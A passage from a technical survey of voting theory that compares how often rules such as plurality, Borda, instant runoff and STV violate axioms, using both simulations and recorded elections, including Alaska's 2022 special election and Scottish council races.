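| Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young | 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny–Young, Dodgson | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Black, Slater, Copeland | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coombs | (m − 1)/(3m − 1) | 0.29 | 0.31 |
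| Bucklin | (m − 2)/(2m − 2) | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Kim–Roush | (m − 2)/m | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bucklin elects the alternative with the best median position on the ballots, and Kim–Roush repeatedly eliminates all alternatives with more last-place rankings than average. The formulas hold for three or more alternatives, except that Slater requires at least four and Copeland at least five. With fewer alternatives, the thresholds for these two rules depend on how the rules break ties.

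A lower threshold means that a smaller lead protects the winner. The order of the rules changes with the number of alternatives. Plurality has a lower threshold than Black's rule with five alternatives, the same one with six, and a higher one with seven or more. Borda is among the most vulnerable rules here, although it takes more voters to manipulate than plurality in a large IC election. The two results are compatible because the IC result concerns the size of the smallest coalition that can change a close race, while the threshold concerns whether any coalition can overcome a clear lead.

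### Tests on film ratings and political elections

Durand tested the predictions on two datasets with 3 to 11 alternatives. One has 2,243 profiles from Netflix film ratings, and the other has 162 political elections collected by the US organization FairVote. Durand added randomly perturbed copies of these profiles, bringing the totals to 11,215 and 10,044. The FairVote profiles are especially far from independent, because all 10,044 derive from the same 162 elections. Many FairVote voters also ranked only some of the candidates, and Durand filled in the rest at random.

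The 2025 study looked at instant runoff:

| Share of profiles | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner exists | 99.30% | 99.98% |
| Instant runoff is immune to every coalition | 95.87% | 96.30% |
| Super Condorcet Winner exists | 94.05% | 96.20% |

A Super Condorcet Winner thus exists in 98 percent of the immune profiles in the Netflix data and in more than 99 percent of those in the FairVote data. The condition covers every subset of alternatives, but a modest lead is enough to meet it if the lead persists across the subsets.

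The 2026 study compared all the rules and found that, among profiles with at least five alternatives, the manipulable shares within the maximin family differed by less than half a percentage point in both datasets. The same was true of the Baldwin family, apart from Dodgson, for which the software could not determine whether about 5 percent of profiles were manipulable. Shares in the Black family were within 1 point of each other in the Netflix data and within 1 to 4 points in the FairVote data, depending on how many of the undetermined profiles are manipulable.

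The thresholds also predicted much of the order between families. In the Netflix data, the observed rate for instant runoff stayed below 12 percent for every number of alternatives. Plurality, the maximin family and the Baldwin family all have a threshold of 1/7 with three alternatives. Their observed rates started equal and then separated in the predicted order. The rate for plurality with runoff started below that of the maximin family and rose above it between seven and eight alternatives, while the theory predicted the crossing at nine. With five alternatives, the predicted and observed rankings of the rules agreed closely in both datasets.

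The model's thresholds only order the rules for a given lead. They don't include how far ahead the leading candidate usually is, so the model doesn't predict how often manipulation is possible. For example, the thresholds alone can't show that FairVote profiles were much less manipulable than Netflix profiles under most rules.

Some predictions about the order of the rules also failed. Coombs was more manipulable than predicted throughout the Netflix data. Bucklin was more manipulable than predicted with three alternatives and less manipulable than predicted with four or more. Veto and Kim–Roush had nearly identical rates, close to the maximum, in both datasets, although their thresholds with five alternatives are 1 and 0.6. With few alternatives, both were less manipulable relative to the other rules than the theory implies.

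Durand attributes these failures to the lower part of the ballots in Perturbed Culture. The model makes A more likely to be ranked first, but only the alternative at the bottom of the reference ranking is more likely to be ranked last. A gets as many last places on average as each of the remaining alternatives, so it has no lead over them under veto, however large θ is. Bucklin has a similar problem because the alternatives in second and third place in the reference ranking are more likely to get those places on the ballots. The Mallows model may suit these rules better because it also makes a strong alternative less likely to be near the bottom, but its thresholds would be harder to calculate.

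## Computer simulations of elections

A simulation estimates how often a voting rule fails an axiom by drawing random profiles, running the rule on each, and calculating the share on which the axiom fails. This is useful for a club with 50 members and seven candidates, because exact counts stop at about four candidates and the general theorems leave out the constants needed to calculate a frequency. A simulation can also test a dozen axioms on the same ballots and record which fail together.

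If the true violation rate is p and the simulation draws N independent profiles, the estimate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N).

With 25,000 draws and a true rate of 5 percent, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.14 percentage points, so about 95 percent of such simulations give an estimate between 4.7 and 5.3 percent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

Brandt, Geist and Strobel used 100,000 profiles, each with four alternatives and about 200 voters. Maximin elected the Condorcet loser in 0.06 percent of them, and the sample was large enough to keep the standard error of that rate below 0.01 percentage points. According to Bardier, they concluded that this failure matters less in practice than another, in which removing losing alternatives changes the winner.

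Simulations cannot reliably detect very rare failures. If no violation appears in N draws, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/N, or 0.012 percent for 25,000 draws. A simulation of this size could not distinguish the earlier bound of one in 89 million for Pareto violations from a rate of one in 10,000.

### Axioms that require a search

Testing participation and strategy-proofness requires rerunning the election with changed ballots. With 50 voters and five alternatives, a simulation has to try at most 50 single abstentions and 50 × 119 = 5,950 single misreports, which is easy. But 50 voters can form about 10¹⁵ different groups, so a simulation that lets groups abstain or misreport together usually has to leave most of them out.

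Trying only single voters can miss a failure completely. Plassmann and Tideman (2014), in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, give an example for Bucklin's rule. With three alternatives, this rule elects anyone with a majority of first places, and otherwise the alternative with the most first and second places combined. Take 31 voters:

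- 10 voters: ABC
- 5 voters: ACB
- 5 voters: CBA
- 4 voters: CAB
- 4 voters: BCA
- 3 voters: BAC

A has 15 first places, one short of a majority, and A and B each have 22 first and second places combined. Suppose the tie-break favours B. If one CAB voter stays at home, A is still one short of a majority and now trails B 21 to 22. If two stay at home, A's 15 first places are a majority of the remaining 29, so A wins, and both absent voters prefer A to B.

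For some rules, a theorem makes the search unnecessary, as the quarter-of-first-places condition does for monotonicity failures under instant runoff with three alternatives. Where no such condition exists, researchers sample the changed profiles, which understates the violation rate. In the earlier 17-voter example, A loses under instant runoff if both BAC voters move it to the top, but the failure disappears if any of the other nine voters who don't rank A first also moves it to the top. If each of these eleven voters independently raises A to the top with probability 1/2, and ties between B and C favour B, the failure appears on average in one of 2,048 samples, even though the profile counts as a violation under the exact definition.

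In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) used a sampled search of this kind. They studied a method that chooses which voting rule to apply to a set of ballots. The method repeatedly splits the voters into two random groups, runs each candidate rule on both, and picks the rule whose two rankings disagree least on average. The method can violate monotonicity even if every candidate rule satisfies it. In their example, it picks veto, which ranks alternative B second of four. When a fifth of the voters move B up one place, the method switches to plurality, which ranks B third.

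Berker and colleagues tested the method on 500 profiles of 100 voters from each of five models, with 5 to 20 alternatives. The models were IC, an urn, Mallows, single-peaked ballots and Plackett–Luce, in which voters fill their ballots from the top down, choosing each alternative with probability proportional to a fixed strength. For each test of monotonicity, they had a random 20 to 80 percent of the voters raise the top alternative. They also tested whether the method picks the same rule for a combined electorate when it picks that rule for both of its parts. With ten or more alternatives, each kind of failure occurred in under 5 percent of tests, except for monotonicity failures under IC. These figures give the chance that a random change exposes a failure, so the share of profiles in which some change would cause one could be much higher.

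### Thirteen axioms for electing committees

Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, avoided the search by choosing thirteen axioms that depend only on a profile and its outcome. They studied rules that elect a committee of k members. Their profiles had 50 voters and five to seven alternatives, and they drew 25,000 for each combination of ballot model, number of alternatives and committee size. Three of the axioms were the hardest to satisfy:

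- The **Condorcet committee** axiom requires that if there is a committee whose every member beats every outsider head to head, the rule elects it.
- **Dummett's condition** requires that if a fraction ℓ/k of the voters put the same ℓ alternatives on top, all ℓ get seats.
- **Local stability** fails if at least n/k voters all prefer the same outsider to every committee member.

The table gives violation rates for elections with seven alternatives, averaged over all ballot models and committee sizes. Borda, bloc voting and the single non-transferable vote (SNTV) elect the k alternatives with the most points, where k is the committee size. Under bloc voting, each voter gives one point to each of their top k alternatives, and under SNTV, only to their first choice. The single transferable vote (STV) is the committee version of instant runoff, and it transfers surplus votes as well as those of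 eliminated alternatives. Chamberlin–Courant maximizes the number of voters who have at least one of their top k alternatives on the committee.

| Rule | Average of 13 axioms | Condorcet committee | Dummett | Local stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 2.1% | 12.5% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Bloc voting | 3.9% | 25.4% | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| STV | 4.8% | 44.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| SNTV | 9.9% | 61.9% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
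| Chamberlin–Courant | 19.5% | 75.6% | 30.8% | 30.1% |
| Random committee | 23.7% | 84.5% | 32.6% | 41.9% |
| Fewest violations possible | 0.9% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 5.9% |

Borda does well even on Dummett's condition, which concerns proportional representation, whereas Chamberlin–Courant, which is meant to represent as many voters as possible, does little better than chance. Much of Chamberlin–Courant's poor result is due to ties, because many committees often satisfy the same number of voters and the simulation chose among them alphabetically. Breaking ties instead by the number of voters with two of their top k alternatives on the committee, then three, and so on, lowers the average from 19.5 to 6.1 percent. SNTV had a similar problem when all ballots were identical, since one alternative got every point and the simulation filled the other seats alphabetically.

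Caiata and colleagues also trained neural networks to pick the committee with the fewest violations. The networks' average violation rate was 1.7 percent, lower than that of any existing rule in the study. Networks trained on only six axioms, chosen because they imply the other seven under certain conditions, violated those six more often than networks trained on all thirteen (6.9 percent against 2.8 percent). Adjusting Borda's points is a more transparent alternative. For a single winner among seven alternatives, a computer search found the scores 1, 0.69, 0.51, 0.30, 0.08, 0.05 and 0, which reduced Borda's average violation rate from 1.0 to 0.8 percent.

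### How the ballot model changes the order of the rules

Caiata and colleagues found that most rules violated axioms more often in models where voters largely agree than under IC. Many axioms apply only when voters agree on something, which voters rarely do under IC. Results also differed between models with similar names. Many rules often violated local stability with Vincent Conitzer's method of drawing single-peaked ballots, but not with Toby Walsh's.

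With three alternatives in the order A, B, C from left to right, the single-peaked rankings are ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA. Walsh's method makes all four equally probable, so half the voters are expected to put B first. Conitzer's method draws each voter's favourite uniformly and then adds neighbours from the left or right at random, so each alternative is expected to get a third of the first places. In a large electorate, B is almost certainly the Condorcet winner under both methods. Plurality almost always elects B under Walsh's method. Under Conitzer's method, plurality fails to elect B two thirds of the time, and instant runoff eliminates B a third of the time.

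A simple spatial model, with voters spread evenly along a line and three candidates at random points on it, lies between these extremes. Voters rank the candidates by distance, so the candidate closest to the midpoint is the Condorcet winner. Half the time this is one of the two outer candidates, who then has a majority of first places and wins under plurality and instant runoff. The other half of the time it is the middle candidate, who can lose first places to rivals on both sides. Integrating over the candidates' positions shows that a middle Condorcet winner has the fewest first places, and so loses under instant runoff, in 7/36 of all elections. It lacks the most first places, and so loses under plurality, in 14/36. Borda always elects a middle Condorcet winner, but when the Condorcet winner is an outer candidate, it elects the middle candidate instead a third of the time. Veto always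 elects the middle candidate, because nobody ranks it last.

These are the violation rates for the Condorcet criterion with three alternatives in a large electorate:

| Ballot model | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC | 22% | 3% | 9% | 22% |
| IAC (urn with one extra slip) | 11% | 3% | 8% | 35% |
| Evenly spread voters on a line | 39% | 19% | 17% | 50% |
| Single-peaked, Conitzer | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
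| Single-peaked, Walsh | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mallows, fixed φ below 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Instant runoff does best under IC and IAC, but Borda does better on the line and under Conitzer's method. The four rules do equally well under the last two models.

Plassmann and Tideman tried to settle which model to use by fitting one to data. They placed three candidates on a plane, with voters scattered around a centre in a bell-shaped distribution. The lines midway between pairs of candidates cut the plane into six sectors, one for each ranking, and the share of the voter distribution in a sector is the probability of that ranking. They chose the distribution of the candidates' positions to match observed ballots, then simulated 16 million elections to estimate how often 14 voting rules produce ties and each of nine paradoxes.

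Two Condorcet extensions, Black's rule and Nanson's rule, had most of these problems least often, especially with few voters. Bucklin, plurality and veto tended to do worst, especially with many voters. In the fitted model, the probability of a majority cycle approaches about 0.085 percent as the electorate grows, roughly a hundredth of the limit under IC. This favours Condorcet extensions, since many of their failures occur in or near cycles. The main limitation is that Plassmann and Tideman had no practical way to calculate the ranking probabilities for four candidates.

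*Statistical evaluation of voting rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2016) found that among the 54 rules it compared, instant runoff was one of the most resistant to manipulation, with similar results across six ballot models.

### From violation rates to a choice of rule

The simplest way to use such a table is to pick the rule with the lowest average violation rate, but that choice depends on which axioms are included. In Caiata and colleagues' results, Borda's average is less than half of STV's, and nearly all of the gap comes from the Condorcet committee axiom. Without it, the averages are 1.3 percent for Borda and 1.6 percent for STV. On the six axioms about representation, STV's average is 0.03 percent and Borda's is 2.2 percent. On a few dozen recorded profiles with six or seven alternatives, STV's overall average was slightly lower than Borda's.

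The average also counts some failures more than once, because three of the thirteen axioms form a chain in which each implies the next. A rule that fails the weakest therefore fails all three. The ballot models overlap too, since eight of the sixteen basic models are spatial and that family gets half the weight.

The violation rate of each axiom also does not determine how often several axioms hold together. The probability that all thirteen hold is at most one minus the largest rate and at least one minus the sum of the rates. This range is 37 to 56 percent for STV and 72 to 88 percent for Borda, so Borda satisfies all thirteen more often, regardless of which failures coincide. For rules with closer rates, the ranges would overlap, and comparing the rules would require recording which axioms fail together.

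For every set S of axioms, Bardier defines p(S) as the probability that the rule satisfies all of them, and u(S) as the value that the person choosing a rule places on having them all. Adding an axiom to S cannot lower u(S). Two axioms can be worth more together than separately. For instance, electing the Condorcet winner on the submitted ballots matters more if voters have no reason to misreport their preferences.

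Multiplying each p(S) by u(S) and adding up would count the same success several times, because a profile that satisfies three axioms also satisfies every pair of them. Bardier instead uses the probability α(S) that the rule satisfies the axioms in S and no others. It follows from the p values by adding and subtracting over all larger sets:

α(S) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · p(T), summed over all sets T that contain S.

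The rule's score is its expected value, the sum of u(S) · α(S) over all sets of axioms S, where u(S) is the value of satisfying exactly the axioms in S and α(S) is the probability that the rule does so. Bardier proved that this is the only continuous score that meets two conditions. First, if two rules satisfy exactly the axioms in S equally often, a change in u(S) must affect both scores equally. Second, if a rule always satisfies either all of S or no axioms at all, its score must be u(S) times the probability that it satisfies S.

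Two of his numerical examples can serve as competing rules, F and G. Rule F satisfies axioms 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, and rule G with probabilities 1, 0.8 and 0.4. Suppose one axiom is worth 1 point, any two are worth 3, and all three are worth 6.

| Axioms that hold, with no others | Rule F | Rule G | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
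| 1 and 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 6 |
| **Expected value** | **3.25** | **3.75** | |

G wins with these values. If the value of a set of axioms were the sum of their weights, the score would be a weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying each of the three axioms, and F would win if axiom 3 had more than three times the weight of axiom 1.

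Thirteen axioms form 8,191 non-empty sets, too many for anyone to value one by one, so in practice the values would have to follow a simple formula. Sampling is less of a problem, since a simulation can look up the value of the set of axioms satisfied at each sampled profile and average the results.

Bardier also measures how much each axiom contributes to the failures. He uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain or cost among players. Here it divides the probability of each profile with a failure equally among the axioms that fail there. Rule F satisfies all three axioms with probability 0.25, which leaves 0.75 to divide. Axiom 3 gets 0.475, axiom 1 gets 0.175 and axiom 2 gets 0.1.

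This describes the rule more than the axioms, because a badly designed rule can fail an axiom that is compatible with all the others. For axioms that concern a single profile, Bardier therefore suggests reading p(S) as the probability that some outcome satisfies everything in S. He assumes that these probabilities obey the same consistency conditions, but a majority cycle is a counterexample. Suppose the three requirements are that A must not beat the winner, that B must not, and that C must not. If A, B and C form a cycle, any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three. The formula for α then gives each single requirement a probability of −1. The Shapley formula itself still gives a sensible answer, assigning each requirement a third of the blame.

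All these scores depend on the ballot model. When several models are plausible, Bardier suggests averaging over them, comparing worst cases, or ranking one rule above another only if it does better under every model. In the table of Condorcet violations, Borda has the lowest worst-case rate, at 17 percent, but neither Borda nor instant runoff does better than the other under every model.

Comparing violations by set inclusion requires no ballot model. One rule is better than another in this sense if it violates the axioms only at profiles where the other does too. For example, if plurality elects the Condorcet winner, then a runoff between the top two does too, since the Condorcet winner reaches the runoff and wins it. The runoff therefore cannot violate the Condorcet criterion more often than plurality under any model. But most pairs of rules are not comparable. At the nine-voter profile,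 Borda elects the Condorcet winner and instant runoff doesn't, while the reverse holds with 7 BAC voters and 5 ACB voters. Even plurality and the runoff stop being comparable once participation is added to the axioms, because only plurality always satisfies it. Bardier's score agrees with set inclusion when two rules are comparable, and otherwise ranks them using the probabilities.

According to Bardier, Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly studied rules that return a full ranking and measured how many pairs or triples of alternatives satisfy an axiom, rather than how many profiles do. Suppose there are ten alternatives, and thus 45 pairs, and a rule must satisfy IIA and never cycle. A dictatorship respects unanimous preferences on all 45 pairs, but one voter decides every pair. If the rule instead always ranks five alternatives above the other five and lets a different voter rank each group,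 no voter decides more than 10 pairs, but the rule respects unanimity on only 20. If it ranks five groups of two in a fixed order and decides within each group by majority, there is no dictator even within a group, but the rule respects unanimity on only 5 pairs. This count needs no assumption about ballots, but it gives a pair of hopeless candidates the same weight as the two front-runners.

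## Recorded elections

Simulated violation rates vary widely with the ballot model. Using real ballots avoids this problem, and researchers now have thousands of sets, mostly from American, Scottish and Australian elections.

### How often a Condorcet winner exists

In 2014, Adrian Van Deemen reviewed 37 studies covering 265 elections. Majority cycles occurred in 25 of the elections, or 9.4 percent, which is close to the 8.8 percent expected under IC for three alternatives and many voters. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the elections differed in their numbers of voters and alternatives, and researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle than one without.

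Newer counts avoid this bias by checking every election in an archive. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four of them:

| Archive | Elections | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly local | 538 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
| Australian state and mayoral | 328 | 328 (100%) |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) |

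Two of the 538 American elections had no Condorcet winner. With three candidates in every election, IC would predict about 47 such elections and IAC about 34. The average election had five candidates, and both models predict more such elections as the number of candidates grows.

The internet polls come from a free service that anyone can use to run a vote. They are much smaller, and those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in 17 percent of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1 percent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 percent of those with at least 300. Under IC, cycles become slightly more common as voters are added. The opposite trend in these polls suggests that real groups lean towards a shared ranking, as in Perturbed Culture, although large polls may also differ from small ones in other ways, such as the number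 of options.

Both American cycles were narrow. In a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15, with about 9,000 ballots among the three. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, Resnick beat Manigo by 557 votes, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Changing a few dozen ballots would have broken either cycle, so neither resembles the wide three-way split an adversary would choose in the semi-random model.

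### Results from PrefLib

PrefLib is a public library of preference data. Xia tested two axioms on 315 of its election profiles, all with complete rankings:

| Rule | Condorcet criterion holds | Participation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 96.8% | 100% |
| Borda | 92.4% | 100% |
| Veto | 74.2% | 100% |
| STV | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Black | 100% | 99.4% |
| Copeland | 100% | 99.7% |
| Maximin, Schulze, ranked pairs | 100% | 100% |

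Each profile accounts for 0.3 percentage points, so participation failed at one profile under STV, one under Copeland and two under Black. Plurality failed to elect the Condorcet winner ten times, and Borda failed to do so 24 times. Xia concludes that the Condorcet criterion is a bigger practical concern than participation. This agrees with the smoothed analysis by Flanigan and colleagues, in which noise makes participation failures by single voters rare in large electorates but doesn't stop plurality, Borda and veto from missing the Condorcet winner. However, the participation figures cover only abstentions by single voters, not by groups.

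Plurality did better than Borda here, whereas Borda does better under both IC and IAC. A likely reason is that many real elections have a candidate with more than half of the first places, which almost never happens in a large electorate under IC. Plurality always elects such a candidate, but Borda may not. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (McCune and Wilson, 2025) includes 132 recorded elections with exactly three candidates, and 68 of them had such a candidate.

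Caiata and colleagues also measured violation rates for committee elections on recorded profiles with five alternatives. Borda averaged 1.5 percent over their thirteen axioms, STV 1.9 percent and SNTV 5.5 percent. On the recorded profiles with six or seven alternatives, STV had a slightly lower rate than Borda. Neither difference between Borda and STV means much, because the sample with five alternatives is so small that one violation changes a rule's rate on an axiom by 1.8 percentage points. The neural networks did worse than all three rules, at 8.1 percent, although they had done better than every existing rule on simulated ballots with seven alternatives.

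Xia also counted ties on PrefLib. Borda tied in 1.6 percent of profiles, Copeland in 2.6 percent and veto in 31.3 percent. Copeland's frequent ties under IC come mainly from majority cycles, which real elections rarely have. Xia attributes veto's high rate to profiles with more alternatives than voters, where several alternatives often receive no last-place votes. If nine judges rank ten competitors, for example, veto avoids a tie only if each judge puts a different competitor last.

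### Instant runoff in the United States

Most research on recorded failures concerns instant runoff, because the places that use it publish ranked ballots. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) collects 182 political elections in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes. On incomplete ballots, it treats all unlisted candidates as tied for last place.

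The last column of the table gives comparable rates under IAC. Each is the limit for three alternatives from an earlier section, divided by 7/16, the probability under IAC that no alternative has a majority of first places. None of these failures can occur when an alternative has such a majority.

| Failure | Elections | Share | IAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner loses | 2 | 1.1% | 7% |
| Raising the winner makes it lose | 3 | 1.6% | 10% |
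| Lowering a loser makes it win | 2 | 1.1% | 4% |
| A group gains by staying at home | 1 | 0.5% | 9% |

These counts are too small to estimate the true rates precisely. Three failures in 182 elections are compatible with a long-run rate of about 0.3 to 4.7 percent. Even the top of that range is less than half the IAC figure for the same failure.

Graham-Squire and McCune also found seven compromise failures, in which some voters could have elected a candidate they prefer to the winner by moving that candidate to first place. In a 2008 race in Pierce County, Washington, the compromise would have worked if 15,000 supporters of Bunney, the first-round leader, had made it. If more than about 26,500 had done so, Bunney would have been eliminated and the original winner would have won again. Graham-Squire and McCune doubt that voters could plan such a precise compromise.

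*Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) reports a monotonicity failure that involved only 40 voters. Manigo was eliminated with the fewest first-place votes, and Hutchinson then beat Resnick. If 40 of Resnick's supporters had ranked Manigo above him, Hutchinson would have been eliminated first and Resnick would have beaten Manigo in the final round.

In *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) studied 401 American and 325 Australian elections, this time including those with a first-round majority. Besides the previously known American cases, instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner in a 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill, New South Wales, and a 2021 council election in Moab, Utah.

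Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, applied five versions of the Borda count to 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023. These versions cannot have monotonicity failures, and a majority favourite rarely or never lost under them. But they produced more compromise failures than instant runoff, and more cases where voters would gain by listing fewer candidates.

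### Alaska's special election of August 2022

In August 2022, Alaska filled a vacant seat in the US House of Representatives by instant runoff. The candidates were two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, and a Democrat, Mary Peltola. Graham-Squire and McCune give these ballots, leaving out write-in candidates:

| First choice | Second choice | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Begich | Palin | 27,070 |
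| Begich | Peltola | 15,478 |
| Begich | none | 11,262 |
| Palin | Begich | 34,078 |
| Palin | Peltola | 3,659 |
| Palin | none | 21,237 |
| Peltola | Begich | 47,407 |
| Peltola | Palin | 4,647 |
| Peltola | none | 23,733 |

Begich had the fewest first-place votes, about 53,800, compared with 59,000 for Palin and 75,800 for Peltola. After he was eliminated, Peltola beat Palin by about 91,300 to 86,000. But Begich was the Condorcet winner, because more voters ranked him above Palin than below her (101,217 to 63,621), and more ranked him above Peltola than below her (87,888 to 79,446).

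The election also violated participation for groups. Suppose 5,400 voters with the ranking Palin, Begich, Peltola had stayed at home. Palin would have been eliminated first, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 82,488 to 79,446. Those voters would have got their second choice instead of their last. This result requires between about 5,200 and 8,400 abstentions, because Palin still reaches the final with fewer and Begich loses it with more.

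Monotonicity failed as well. If 6,000 voters who listed only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would again have dropped out and Peltola would have lost to Begich. Begich had 28.5 percent of first places, which meets the one-quarter threshold that Lepelley and colleagues derived for complete ballots.

The other American Condorcet failure among the 182 elections, the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont, followed a similar pattern. The Condorcet winner, Montroll, had the fewest first-place votes of the last three candidates and was eliminated. The city later repealed instant runoff, so even a very rare failure can lead a city to abandon a rule.

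### Scottish council elections

Scotland elects most of its local councillors by STV in wards with three or four seats. A candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota, which with three seats is just over a quarter of the votes. If a winner has more votes than the quota, the surplus passes to the next candidate on each of the winner's ballots at a reduced weight.

McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, searched 1,079 elections, all but 30 of them with several seats. They found failures in 62:

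- In 39 elections, a candidate would have gained a seat if some voters who preferred that candidate to one of the winners had stayed at home.
- In 23, a winner would have lost their seat by moving up on some ballots.
- In 17, a loser would have won a seat by moving down on some ballots. Eight of these count only under a looser definition that allows changes to ballots listing a single candidate.
- In 9, a candidate would have won if there had been fewer seats.

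Some elections appear under more than one heading. Only the last kind is easy to check with certainty. For the others, the programs had to search for a suitable set of ballots to change, so the counts are lower bounds. McCune and Graham-Squire believe, however, that they found all or nearly all cases.

No-show failures were the rarest kind in the American data but the most common here. The quota creates a new way for them to occur, as in a West Lothian ward in 2022. A Labour candidate, Paul, exceeded the quota by nine votes, and about seven of these passed to the other Labour candidate, Sullivan. Sullivan later beat the Conservative, Fairbairn, to the last seat by about two votes. If ten voters who ranked Paul first and Fairbairn second had stayed at home, Paul would still have won, but with only one vote to pass on, and Fairbairn would have beaten Sullivan by about four. Under instant runoff,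 abstaining can help only if it changes the order in which candidates drop out.

### An axiom that often fails

Consistency, which requires a candidate who wins both parts of a divided electorate to win overall, fails far more often. McCune and Wilson (2025) tested it under instant runoff on 416 single-winner elections, each reduced to its last three candidates. In 103 of them, or 24.8 percent, the ballots could be divided into two groups so that the same losing candidate won both. Their simulations gave nearly the same rate under IAC, 24.7 percent, but 100 percent under IC.

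A 2023 council race in Minneapolis shows how little it takes. Cashman had 3,869 first places, Graham 3,810 and Foxworth 290, and Cashman beat Graham in the final by 4,054 to 3,878. One can nevertheless split the ballots so that Graham wins twice:

1. Put into the first group 222 Foxworth ballots, all except the 68 that rank Graham second. Add 201 Graham ballots and 200 Cashman ballots that rank Graham second. Cashman drops out, and Graham beats Foxworth by 401 to 222.
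2. The second group has 3,669 ballots for Cashman, 3,609 for Graham, and the 68 Foxworth ballots that rank Graham second. Foxworth drops out, and Graham beats Cashman by 3,677 to 3,669.

Such a split has no political meaning, and it is hard to see what complaint it gives Graham. McCune and Wilson therefore also looked for splits that keep each precinct whole. Of the 304 elections with precinct data, only nine (3.0 percent) had one. An axiom's violation rate can thus change by a factor of eight depending on which groups of voters one considers relevant.

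### What recorded ballots leave out

Many voters rank only some of the candidates. In Scottish wards with four seats and seven candidates, the average ballot listed 3.2 names. In American elections reduced to three candidates, about 35 percent of ballots typically list only one. Some of these voters may be indifferent between the other two, and some may have run out of space on the ballot, which in Minneapolis, for example, allows only three names. In 95 of the 182 American elections, the winner's final total was less than half of all ballots cast, because so many ballots listed neither finalist.

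How incomplete ballots are scored or filled in can change the result. In the 2021 Minneapolis cycle, Worlobah has the lowest Borda score if unlisted candidates get no points, Gordon if they get half a point each, and Arab if they get one point each. McCune and Wilson (2026) compared Scottish ballots as cast with a version in which they filled in the missing rankings proportionally. Instant runoff elected the loser under Bucklin's rule, usually the candidate with the fewest first and second places combined, 2.3 percent of the time with the ballots as cast and more than 7 percent of the time with the completed ones.

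Strategic voting can also hide failures, because ballots may not show what voters truly prefer. If 5,400 of Palin's supporters had ranked Begich first to stop Peltola, Begich would have won and the ballots would have shown no Condorcet failure. Graham-Squire and McCune found little sign of strategic voting in Alaska. The same three candidates stood again in November 2022, when Peltola was the Condorcet winner. Palin again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich, although her supporters had just seen the result of ranking her first.

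Voters also respond to the rule in use. The PrefLib figure for plurality comes from applying plurality to ranked ballots, but in a real plurality election some voters would abandon weak candidates, and some of those candidates might not stand. Most Scottish voters were filling three or four seats, and parties often ran several candidates, so whether those ballots contain a Condorcet winner is weak evidence of how Scots would vote for a mayor.

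The elections aren't a random sample either. New York City, San Francisco and Minneapolis supplied 99 of the 182 American elections, and 41 of those 99 were held in New York City in 2021. High rates of Condorcet winners in such archives are good evidence about similar elections, but weaker evidence about small committees, as the internet polls show.

### Counting only close elections

Most of these failures cannot occur in a landslide, so including landslides lowers the failure rate without showing how a rule performs in difficult elections. McCune and Graham-Squire summarize an earlier study by Graham-Squire and Zayatz that found one monotonicity failure, in Burlington. That is 0.7 percent of the study's 135 elections, 2.7 percent of the 37 that went to a second round, and 7.7 percent of the 13 that were competitive among three candidates.

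McCune and Graham-Squire applied the same idea to the Scottish wards with several seats. They called an election close if, in some round, three remaining candidates had similar totals and included both an eventual winner and an eventual loser. When the smallest of the three totals had to be at least half the largest, 865 elections were close, and 7.1 percent of them had a failure. When it had to be at least 95 percent of the largest, 43 elections were close, and 13 of them (30 percent) had a failure. Theoretical studies of close races with three candidates and one winner give monotonicity failure rates between 12.5 and 51 percent.

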